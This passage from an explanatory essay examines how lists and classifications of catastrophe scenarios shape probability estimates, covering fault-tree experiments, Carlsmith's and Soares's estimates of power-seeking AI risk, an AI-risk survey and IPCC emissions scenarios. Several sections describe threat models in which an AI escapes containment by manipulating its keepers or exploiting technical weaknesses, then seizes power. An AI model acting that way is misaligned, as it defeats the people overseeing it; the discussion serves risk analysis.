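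So the structure is useful once the analyst has numbers for it. But if all three conditions are ten times less likely, the same reasoning gives a range of 1% to 5%. The relations between the probabilities are the same in both cases, and only their levels differ. An analyst can draw the diagram of causes correctly and still not know which case describes the world.

The estimated probability of a single scenario can span a wide range. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) report in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* that Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's fault tree for an inadvertent nuclear war gave a chance of roughly 0.02% to 7% a year, a 350-fold range.

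Estimates of the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction also differ widely. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Luke Oman, co-author of a 2007 paper on nuclear winter, who put the chance that nobody would survive the paper's scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. They suggest assuming at least a 1 in 100 chance of extinction after any global catastrophe, which is 100 to 1,000 times as high. Part of the difference may be that they allow for further disasters striking a weakened humanity. All three agree that extinction could follow a nuclear war, but this does very little to narrow the range of estimates.

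Causal knowledge can fix a probability when combined with measurements, as it was for the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers knew from orbital theory how asteroids move, but they needed observations to determine where this one was.

### How much "plausible" tells a reader

A list of scenarios reflects judgements about likelihood, because analysts leave out what they consider impossible or negligible, as Bostrom did with supervolcanoes. A scenario's presence on a careful analyst's list is therefore some evidence about its probability.

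A scenario's inclusion on a list is usually weak evidence of its probability, because a scenario can be worth listing at almost any probability. A list for a family picnic might include rain but not lightning, while engineers at a nuclear plant would list an accident with a 1 in 100,000 chance because it would be so destructive. If we know that an analyst's threshold for inclusion was one in a million, an entry could have any probability from one in a million to one. If we don't know the threshold, we can conclude even less.

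Turchin and Denkenberger's list is unusual in giving probabilities for its entries. They give AI that escapes human control a 1% to 10% chance of destroying all life on Earth in the next 100 years, and a particle collider a 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million chance of doing so by producing a black hole or a strangelet (a hypothetical kind of matter). By their estimates, the AI disaster is at least 100,000 times as likely, but a reader could not tell that from the names alone. They also list the expansion of the Sun into a red giant, which is practically certain to happen eventually but has almost no chance of happening this century.

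Calling a scenario "plausible" is hardly more informative about its probability than putting it on the list. When the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy sought reviews of a report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, it asked for numbers. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* explains that it prefers even rough probabilities to words such as "plausible", "unlikely" and "significant risk". One reviewer may call a 2% risk plausible and another may use the same word for a 60% risk, without either noticing that they disagree. Asking for numbers reveals such disagreements, though it doesn't make the reviewers' judgements any better supported.

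### Ten ways to fail

A longer list of pathways can look like evidence of greater risk. Critics sometimes say that arguments about AI risk depend on a chain of events that must all happen: the AI must escape from containment, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do so before anyone detects it. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replies that there are several possible pathways, each of which could be enough by itself.

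A contained AI might escape by manipulating its keepers or exploiting a technical weakness, but its owners might also release it. A company could do so to keep up with competitors, a researcher because confinement seemed cruel, or a team because it wrongly believed the system was safe. Someone close to death might release a dangerous AI in the hope that it would save them. Even an AI that stayed contained could end up in control if people came to follow its advice automatically. Sotala cites algorithmic trading as evidence that companies will trust machines with a great deal. In 2012, a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million.

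*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) has a table listing nine sources of dangerous capability and nine routes to autonomy. The AI's advantage may be enough for world domination or only for a catastrophe, and there may be one AI or several. These options give 324 combinations, before counting how capable an AI would have to be before it turned against people. One combination is the familiar story of a single superintelligence that escapes and takes over. In another, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to many AIs because it is profitable.

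Sotala gives no probabilities for these scenarios, and counting them doesn't provide any. Suppose there are ten pathways and we somehow know that each has a probability of 1%. The chance of at least one still depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the ten pathways | Chance that at least one occurs |
|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 10 × 1% = 10% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% |
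| They always occur together | 1% |

If each pathway had a one-in-a-million probability, the total could not exceed 1 in 100,000 in any of these cases. If all 324 of Sotala's combinations were mutually exclusive, their average probability could not exceed about 0.3%, so some entries in a very long list of mutually exclusive scenarios must be unlikely.

Splitting a pathway into parts does not change its total probability. An analyst who gives 1% to "the AI escapes" might divide this into 0.7% for manipulation and 0.3% for a technical weakness, and the total is still 1%. If the analyst instead gives each part 1%, the estimated risk doubles to 2% only because the list changed. In experiments, people make errors of this kind. Sotala notes that his routes to a decisive advantage over humanity are not mutually exclusive, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures twice.

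Sotala makes a good argument against a different mistake, which is to conclude that AI risk as a whole is small because one detailed scenario is improbable. The total can be much larger than any single part. Blocking one pathway may not reduce the total much either. With ten independent pathways of 1% each, blocking one lowers the total from 9.6% to 8.6%. But the pathways may share a requirement. If they all need an AI of a certain capability, and the chance that anyone builds one is 20%, the total cannot exceed 20%, however many pathways there are.

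### Carlsmith's six conditions and his critics

In the report for which Open Philanthropy sought reviews, Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds his estimate from conditions that must all hold. He first made the report public in 2021. That year the AI safety researcher Nate Soares responded, and Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, includes his own quick figures for the same conditions. The systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold:

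| Condition, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% |
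| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith did not claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for the conditions, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but kept the same six conditions. The same classification of what has to go wrong is therefore compatible with estimates of 1%, 5%, 40% and Soares's 69%.

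Soares objects that multiplying many stages tends to produce a low answer whatever the subject. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each stage a probability of around 50%, and n such stages multiply to 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. He suspects that Carlsmith's 5% owes more to this tendency than to facts about AI. Soares's own estimate was 77% with a three-stage version of the argument, eight points higher than with six stages, and he took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the bias.

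Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result for any number of stages, provided each probability correctly assumes that the earlier conditions hold. But it is difficult to imagine those conditions vividly enough. Suppose each of six conditions has a 50% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 1.6%, but if one underlying fact makes them all true or all false, the chance is 50%. Soares argues that a world in which the early stages have come true probably has some such underlying cause, so the later probabilities should be very high. Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump went wrong by setting these later probabilities too low. The chances of passing successive defence layers can also be linked.

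Carlsmith lists this bias in his report. As a check, he reduced the argument to three conditions with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is weaker support than it looks, because he deliberately tried to keep the numbers consistent between the versions. He also points out that merging stages can hide how many things have to go wrong. In his reply to Soares, he gives the extreme example of somebody who wins the lottery and soon afterwards is hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who judged that story as a single event could easily overestimate its probability.

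The same bias can also lower the estimated chance of survival. Soares describes a chain for survival in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but they show how a moderately uncertain person can reach a low or a high risk by choosing which outcome to break into stages. Carlsmith fairly objected that humanity might survive without all three conditions, but a catastrophe could also happen without all of the six conditions in his own argument. He acknowledges this in his report, where he calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios.

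Neither side can therefore settle the level of risk by counting stages. The table is more useful for finding where they disagree. Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth conditions alone account for a factor of more than 5. On the fifth, Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage without also being able to kill everybody. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and said he had been thinking about revising his figure. If he doubled it to 80%, his product would double to 10%. The change would respond to an argument about what AI systems can do, and the list of conditions would stay the same.

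### Scales with probability built in

Some classifications do have probabilities in their definitions. Richard Binzel devised the Torino scale to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. It combines the size of a possible impact with its probability, so a large, unlikely impact can rank alongside a smaller, likelier one. Turchin and Denkenberger took it as the model for a scale that covers other catastrophes as well:

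| Colour | Probability of extinction in the next 100 years | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | An asteroid like the one linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | A supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | A full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10% to 100% | Loss of control over AI |
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis that is about to start a world war |

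Most of the bands are wide because Turchin and Denkenberger think finer distinctions would be meaningless for such uncertain risks, and often unnecessary. An asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting Earth calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance.

A risk that belongs in the table's orange band has, by definition, a probability between 0.1% and 10%. But to assign nuclear war a colour, somebody must first estimate the probability of extinction through nuclear war. The colour can be no better supported than that estimate, and a reader can ask which event and period the estimate covers and what data and assumptions it rests on. The answers will be much better for an asteroid with a measured orbit than for AI.

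Inferring a probability from a colour is also risky, because Turchin and Denkenberger let other considerations affect the colours. They cite an estimate of less than 2 in 100 million for a disaster at one particle collider, which would correspond to white, but advise green for such experiments because there are many unknowns and the damage could extend far beyond Earth. They classify AI as red, so a reader could easily infer a probability of at least 10%, where the red band starts, but elsewhere they put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 10%.

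In a forum post about the scale, Turchin and Denkenberger write that the probabilities of the most serious risks, such as AI, are unknown, but the necessary level of prevention is known. For these risks, the colour stands for the level of prevention, and a group of experts would choose it after weighing the available information. This may be a sensible way to communicate a recommendation, but it does not provide a probability. If the experts coloured AI red because they thought it needed drastic measures, a policymaker cannot learn from the colour why those measures are needed.

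## How the list of scenarios changes the numbers people give

A classification of scenarios can influence the probabilities people assign to them, even though it doesn't specify any. Analysts usually collect other people's estimates by asking them to assign a probability to each item on a list, and psychologists have found since the 1970s that the answers depend on how the list is drawn up.

### A car that fails to start

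Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the instructions and some of the results. Students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the engine wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch of the tree caused. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing:

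| Cause of the delay | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
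| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

If a tree has no branch for the starting system, a faulty starter belongs under "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39% of delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. On the tree without those branches, "all other problems" should therefore have gained 39 percentage points, but it gained 6. Nearly all the rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. On the other short tree, "all other problems" gained 15 of the 53 points it should have gained. This happened even though the instructions had warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

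The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree put 6.0% under "all other problems". The 16 who saw the first short tree should have put 44.1% there but put 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did slightly better than that description suggests, since they moved 41% of the omitted problems' share to "all other problems" and the students moved 16%, but the groups of mechanics were small.

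A short list can also lower the total probability people give. In another study, people who saw a short fault tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, counting all causes, than people who saw a longer one.

The students may have trusted the diagram, which would make their answers partly reasonable, because a careful author does list the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation and two others, that missing causes don't come to mind and that the categories are ambiguous. But experienced mechanics have little need to rely on someone else's diagram, and they still gave "all other problems" less than half of what they should have.

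In the car experiment, the full tree shows which causes the short ones leave out, but nobody has a full tree for human extinction. If a panel gives "something unforeseen" a low probability, it may have good reasons, or its members may have had trouble thinking of examples.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Splitting a branch has the opposite effect from removing one. *Fault Trees* reports that people considered a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. Adding detail within the tree had only small effects, so a new heading seems to matter more than extra text under an existing one.

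Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people can give different probabilities to the same event when it is described differently. They call dividing a description into its parts "unpacking". In their experiments, unpacking an event raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowered it. The probabilities people gave to an event and its opposite added up to 100%, but those they gave to several parts of an event added up to more than the probability they gave to the whole event.

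Suppose one panel puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century at 5%. Another panel separately estimates the chance of one from natural causes, a laboratory escape and a deliberate attack, at 2%, 3% and 3%. If at most one of these can happen, the total is 8%. The second panel's estimate may be better, because considering each cause separately reminded it of dangers the first panel overlooked. It may also have counted the same vague worry three times. The totals alone are not enough to tell which happened.

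A single part can even get a higher estimate than the whole. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, although every word in the first group is also in the second. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of than words with "n" as the sixth letter.

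### The pull towards equal shares

Even when people have to divide exactly 100% among the items on a list, the list can affect how they divide it. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that assessors' probabilities are biased towards equal shares for all the events listed. They suspect that a typical assessor starts from equal shares, as the principle of indifference would recommend, and then adjusts them too little.

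Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model that adds together a person's support for an event and a term for that starting point. A simple version looks like this:

judged p = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p₀

Here n is the number of items on the list, p₀ is the probability the person would give without any influence from the list, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (equal shares whatever the evidence). Take w = 0.3, a value invented for this example:

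| Probability without the pull (p₀) | On a list of 4 | On a list of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.5% | 31% |
| 5% | 11% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

On the short list, a scenario that should get 5% gets more than twice that. The relative error is far larger for rare events, and a scenario that should get 0.01% gets an estimate 750 times too high. Even a pull of w = 0.01 would raise 0.01% to 0.11% on the list of ten, 11 times too high. This matters for estimates of extinction risk, many of which are well below 1%.

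*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeats and extends a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supports the existence of this pull but describes it as more dependent on context than expected. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found a similar pattern when people divided money among beneficiaries or chose from a menu, though it was weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart. If the same is true of probabilities, the pull should be especially strong for human extinction, which nobody has experienced.

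### Good stories

The way an analyst describes a scenario can also raise the probability people give it. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would happen in 1983.

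An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both includes a suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Students made the same mistake about floods. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

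Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because it is easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to judge how likely both are together. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely. People start from that high figure and don't reduce it enough for the small chance of an invasion.

Gigerenzer (1991) objects to this whole line of research, arguing that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. No forecaster in Istanbul was inconsistent, since each saw only one version of the question. But the two groups came from the same congress, and the group asked about the less likely event gave a figure more than three times as high. A government that had asked only about the invasion and suspension would have received too high a figure, whether or not the forecasters were irrational.

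Soares worried about the opposite bias, in which people split a disaster into stages, multiply moderate probabilities and get a total that is too low. The same chain of events can look too likely as a story and too unlikely as a product of six factors, so an analyst might learn something by trying both. Tversky and Kahneman add that stories lead people to overrate outcomes reached by a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and to underrate outcomes that can come about in many separate, unlikely ways, such as its failure.

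Bostrom warned of a related "good-story bias" in his 2002 paper. People get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, so scenarios that would work well in fiction seem more realistic to them. Few people have seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because it would be dull to watch, so they may dismiss the possibility too easily. Bostrom suggested giving dull scenarios more probability and dramatic ones less.

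He argued this without testing it, but Slovic and colleagues describe some related evidence from two American newspapers. The newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of the number of deaths from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the newspapers. Slovic and colleagues caution that the influence could also run the other way, with editors printing what the public already considers important.

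### A survey of AI catastrophe scenarios

In August 2020, three researchers asked specialists to fill in a list of this kind for AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report 75 replies from 135 people working on AI safety and governance. The respondents were to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability that each of these scenarios was the one that happened:

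| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and people die out or lose all control |
| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence |
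| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic |
| Misuse | Somebody intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe |
| Other scenarios | Anything else |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". These answers assume that a catastrophe occurs, so they don't measure how likely each scenario is overall. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and gives a scenario a 12% share of that, the scenario's overall probability is 1.2%.

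The mean answers for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that each of six options would get if the shares were equal. This suggests that respondents may have simply divided 100% by six.

Most respondents clearly had not divided their probability evenly among the scenarios. Of the respondents, 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios that little. For every named scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70% or more. Averaging opposing views can produce even numbers that no respondent gave. If six researchers were each certain of a different scenario, the mean for each of those scenarios would be 16.7%.

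Clarke and colleagues measured this disagreement as the average distance between the answers and their mean. The distance would be zero if everyone had given every option an equal share, and about 28 percentage points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. The actual distances ranged from 9 to 18 points, so much of the evenness comes from disagreement among the respondents.

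The list may still have pulled their answers toward equal shares. The respondents' median confidence in their estimates was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people with little confidence have little reason to move far from equal shares. Three of the six options describe misaligned AI systems taking control of the future. The median respondent gave those three a total of 50%, the same as equal shares would give them. If the survey had merged them into one option, leaving four options in total, an equal share for the merged option would have been 25%. With a pull of w = 0.3, someone who believed the probability was 50% would then have answered 42.5%. It is unknown whether the respondents would have lowered their answers in this way, because they all saw the same list.

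A longer list might also explain why 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a new scenario can gain only if others lose. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may have decided that something else would probably happen first, without finding the superintelligence scenario itself any less plausible.

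The 20% for "other scenarios" is surprisingly high given the car experiment, in which people gave "all other problems" far too little. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up. Specialists can evidently think of scenarios that aren't on a list, but this doesn't show that 20% was enough. The students with the second short tree gave "all other problems" a similar share, 22.7%, when it should have had 61.1%.

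Clarke and colleagues acknowledge problems with the survey. The scenarios may not have been mutually exclusive. If somebody deliberately built a hostile AI that took over the world, for example, it could presumably count as both superintelligence and misuse. Their definition of an AI catastrophe also included any disaster that better decisions about AI would have averted, such as a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have stopped, but some respondents may not have read it that way. In a comment, one of the survey's authors advised readers to treat the results only as "signposts" to the scenarios people find most plausible.

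### Percentages, odds and menus

The answer format can affect estimates even more than the list of scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public about extinction alongside its tournament. Their median estimate was 5% in one version of the question, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, in another that asked for odds instead of a percentage. The versions also showed different example probabilities, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the drop.

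Some of the difference may have been chance. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes surveys by Spencer Greenberg in which two samples of more than 200 people each answered an identically worded question, and the median estimate was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. A median can jump like this when answers fall into two clusters. If 51 people out of 100 say 1% and 49 say practically zero, the median is 1%, but it drops to practically zero if two of the 51 switch.

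Greenberg's respondents chose from a list of 18 probabilities, six of which were below 1%. In a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest answer was 1 in 100, labeled "No chance, almost no chance". Someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose an answer 10,000 times higher than their own estimate, and the label would have made it seem about right.

Experts may be harder to influence than the public, but the results for the public don't show how much harder. Even if the factor by which experts' estimates fell were a thousand times smaller than the public's, it would still be 750. That would lower the tournament experts' median for extinction caused by AI from 3% to 0.004%.

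### Remedies

A list should have a residual class, because without one respondents can't assign any probability to the scenarios it omits. The car experiment shows that the label alone doesn't help much, since every tree had one. *Support Theory* suggests asking people to first write down a few things that "other scenarios" might include. If unpacking an event raises its judged probability, they should then give the class a larger share. That share may be too large, so it is best to treat the result as a check on the original answer.

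An analyst can also ask for the total before the parts, ideally before anyone has seen the list, so that a short list cannot lower it. Someone who has put all AI catastrophes at 4% can then see that parts adding up to 7% don't fit. But people don't always notice. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and then what percentage were over 55 and had also had a heart attack. Although they had just estimated the larger group, 65% of the students gave the smaller group a higher figure. Small changes to the questions made a large difference:

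| Version of the questions | Students | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with a question about all men over 55 before the combined group | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers of men out of 100, with the question about all men over 55 | 360 | 11% |

It helps to ask about each broad category before their overlap, and to ask for numbers of cases instead of percentages. Tversky and Koehler found that estimates for the parts together exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people judged frequencies. Asking for frequencies is easy with heart attacks, because the men who have them can be counted. For extinction, the analyst would have to ask about something like 1,000 imaginary Earths, and the benefit might not carry over. If the parts still don't fit the total, the analyst should ask the respondents which they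 want to revise. The analyst shouldn't shrink the parts automatically, because the total may be too low if the list reminded people of real dangers.

Another remedy is to use two different lists and compare the answers. In the invented example, a scenario got 11% on a list of 4 and 6.5% on a list of 10. An analyst who knew only these two answers could work out both the pull and the original belief:

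w = (0.11 − 0.065) / (1/4 − 1/10) = 0.3

p₀ = (0.11 − 0.3 × 1/4) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.05

This works only if the formula is right and the pull is equally strong on both lists, which are strong assumptions. Without the formula, an analyst can still report both answers to show readers how much they depend on the list.

Giving the two lists to separate groups works best, because people who fill in both may remember their first answers and make the second set match, which would hide the effect. Separate groups reveal a bias but do not remove it, as the forecasters in Istanbul showed. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with and without statistical training gave similar answers when they saw one version of a question, and that training helped only when the comparison was obvious. An analyst could therefore measure the difference between separate groups, then show everybody both lists and let them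 revise their answers.

Clarke and colleagues could have given half of their respondents a list with the three misaligned-AI scenarios merged into one. With fewer than 40 people in each group and so much disagreement among respondents, they could have detected only a large effect.

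## Scenarios read as forecasts: emissions pathways and AI 2027

Clarke and colleagues asked their respondents for probabilities. People who publish scenarios often neither request probabilities nor give them, but readers assign them anyway. Readers did this with the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and later with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about artificial intelligence. In both cases the authors had explained how they wanted people to read their work, though not always prominently.

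### Forty scenarios and no best guess

Climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends on population, economic growth and technology over a century. In 1996 the IPCC decided to replace its older emissions scenarios, and it published the new set in 2000. *Global-Change Scenarios* (Parson, Burkett, Fisher-Vanden and colleagues, 2007) describes how the set was developed. The writing team wrote four storylines about the 21st century, labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2. Energy-economic models then turned each storyline into numbers, which gave four "marker" scenarios. Two variants of A1, one reliant on fossil fuels and the other mostly free of them, brought the number of scenarios to six. Six modelling teams also tried to reproduce each other's markers and explored a few other cases, for a total of 40 scenarios.

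According to the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios*, its 40 scenarios were meant to cover the range of emissions in the existing literature, leaving out only outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios. The terms of reference also ruled out new climate policies, so none of the scenarios includes any, but their emissions still differ enormously.

The writing team assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. It considered any single path highly uncertain, and noted that every scenario contains subjective elements and that different users would prefer different scenarios. The IPCC also warned that the frequency distribution of the scenarios did not represent their likelihood, and advised against constructing a "best-estimate" scenario from the set.

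That warning was justified. The IPCC explains that 26 of the scenarios shared assumptions about population and economic output, so those within a family were not independent. The number of scenarios in a family also depended partly on how many teams had modelled it, so a seventh team could have added several more without providing new evidence about future emissions.

A caption in the report describes the scenarios as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". "Equally valid" means that each scenario is an acceptable description of a possible future, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean equally probable, which may have weakened the caveat about probabilities.

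### Schneider's objection

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that users would make up their own probabilities if the experts gave none. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument that decision-makers will inevitably assign probabilities themselves, without the techniques experts have for controlling well-known biases.

Schneider illustrated the danger by counting how often warming by 2100 exceeded 3.5°C. The share of outcomes above this threshold depended on which emissions scenarios he combined with which estimates of the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. A policymaker who wanted to know the chance of dangerous warming could therefore get different answers from the same report. The crudest method would be to take the IPCC's projected range for 2100, which was 1.4 to 5.8°C, and treat every temperature in it as equally likely. That gives a 52%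 chance of exceeding 3.5°C:

(5.8 − 3.5) / (5.8 − 1.4) = 0.52

Counting scenarios doesn't solve the problem, because the IPCC grouped them in several ways. It originally divided A1 into four groups by energy source, then merged the coal group with the oil and gas group for its summary. Equal shares give these results:

| What gets an equal share | All of A1 | The fossil-intensive part of A1 |
|---|---|---|
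| The four families, then the three merged groups within A1 | 25% | 8% |
| The six scenarios recommended for general use | 50% | 17% |
| The seven groups before the merger | 57% | 29% |

Governments used this list of scenarios. If warming passed some threshold only in the fossil-intensive ones, the principle of indifference would put the probability of passing it at 8%, 17% or 29%, again depending on an editorial decision about how to group the scenarios under headings.

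An example of Schneider's point soon appeared. In July 2001, Wigley and Raper (2001) published a probabilistic projection of warming in *Science*. They quoted the IPCC's statement that it had assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, and "therefore" treated 35 of them as equally likely. Their 90% interval for warming between 1990 and 2100 was 1.7 to 4.9°C. The calculation also used probability distributions for several physical quantities, but its treatment of emissions does not follow from the IPCC's statement, because declining to say how likely the scenarios are is different from saying that they are equally likely. The IPCC later called the assumption of equal likelihood the most controversial in the study, and Webster and colleagues noted that nobody had intended the scenarios to be treated that way.

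### The reply, and what each side meant by probability

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers need to study all the potential outcomes and should not try to guess which is most likely. The IPCC's 2007 summary places them among those who think climate change involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that experts do not know, or do not agree on, which models are right, what values to put into them or how the parts interact. Under such uncertainty, probabilities elicited from experts might misrepresent how uncertain the future is.

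Emissions also depend on decisions, so publishing a forecast of emissions can change them, whereas publishing an asteroid's impact probability doesn't change its orbit. If a government reads that high emissions are likely and closes its coal plants, its response helps make the forecast wrong.

These are good reasons to expect poor forecasts, but they don't show that probabilities are meaningless here. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, Schneider was asking for a probability, not a frequency, and a probability can account for how governments might react. Grübler and Nakićenović have a stronger practical case. A single probability distribution can hide disagreement between experts, and a user who sees only the distribution may plan for its middle and neglect the rest.

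The dispute left users with a set of scenarios and no agreed way to weight them. Some used only a few of the scenarios, which gave the rest a weight of zero in their studies.

### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate modellers moved to four "representative concentration pathways", each named after the extra heating it would produce in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. Its developers, Keywan Riahi and colleagues, called it "a scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions" in their paper's title.

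Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, observed that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts had focused on RCP8.5, and that people often called it "business as usual". The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) found the same description in scientific and popular writing. The phrase suggests that the world is heading for this scenario unless governments act.

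RCP8.5 describes one way the world could develop without climate policy. The absence of policy makes it easy to mistake for the default, but the 40 scenarios of 2000 had shown that a world without climate policy could follow many other paths. To call RCP8.5 the default, an analyst would have to argue that its assumptions about population, growth and energy were also the most likely. Critics particularly doubted its dramatic expansion of coal use.

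Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They called for more realistic baselines and revived Schneider's proposal to assign probabilities to scenarios.

Several replies followed. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the pathway by comparing it with the record. Total emissions under RCP8.5 were within 1% of the historical total, and it was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They compared it with RCP4.5, a lower pathway, using a projection from the International Energy Agency that assumes only policies already in place:

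| Cumulative emissions up to | RCP8.5 is too high by | RCP4.5 is too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 76.7 billion tonnes of CO2 | 88.1 billion tonnes |
| 2050 | 234.5 billion tonnes | 385.5 billion tonnes |

RCP8.5 is closer in both years, though only slightly in 2030. But one pathway on a short list has to be the closest, and here, if the agency was right, emissions lay well inside a wide gap between pathways. The next generation of scenarios filled that gap. With the same method, two of its intermediate pathways, SSP4-6.0 and SSP2-4.5, fit near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Pathways that start from the same present also take decades to diverge, so a close fit to past emissions is weak evidence about 2100.

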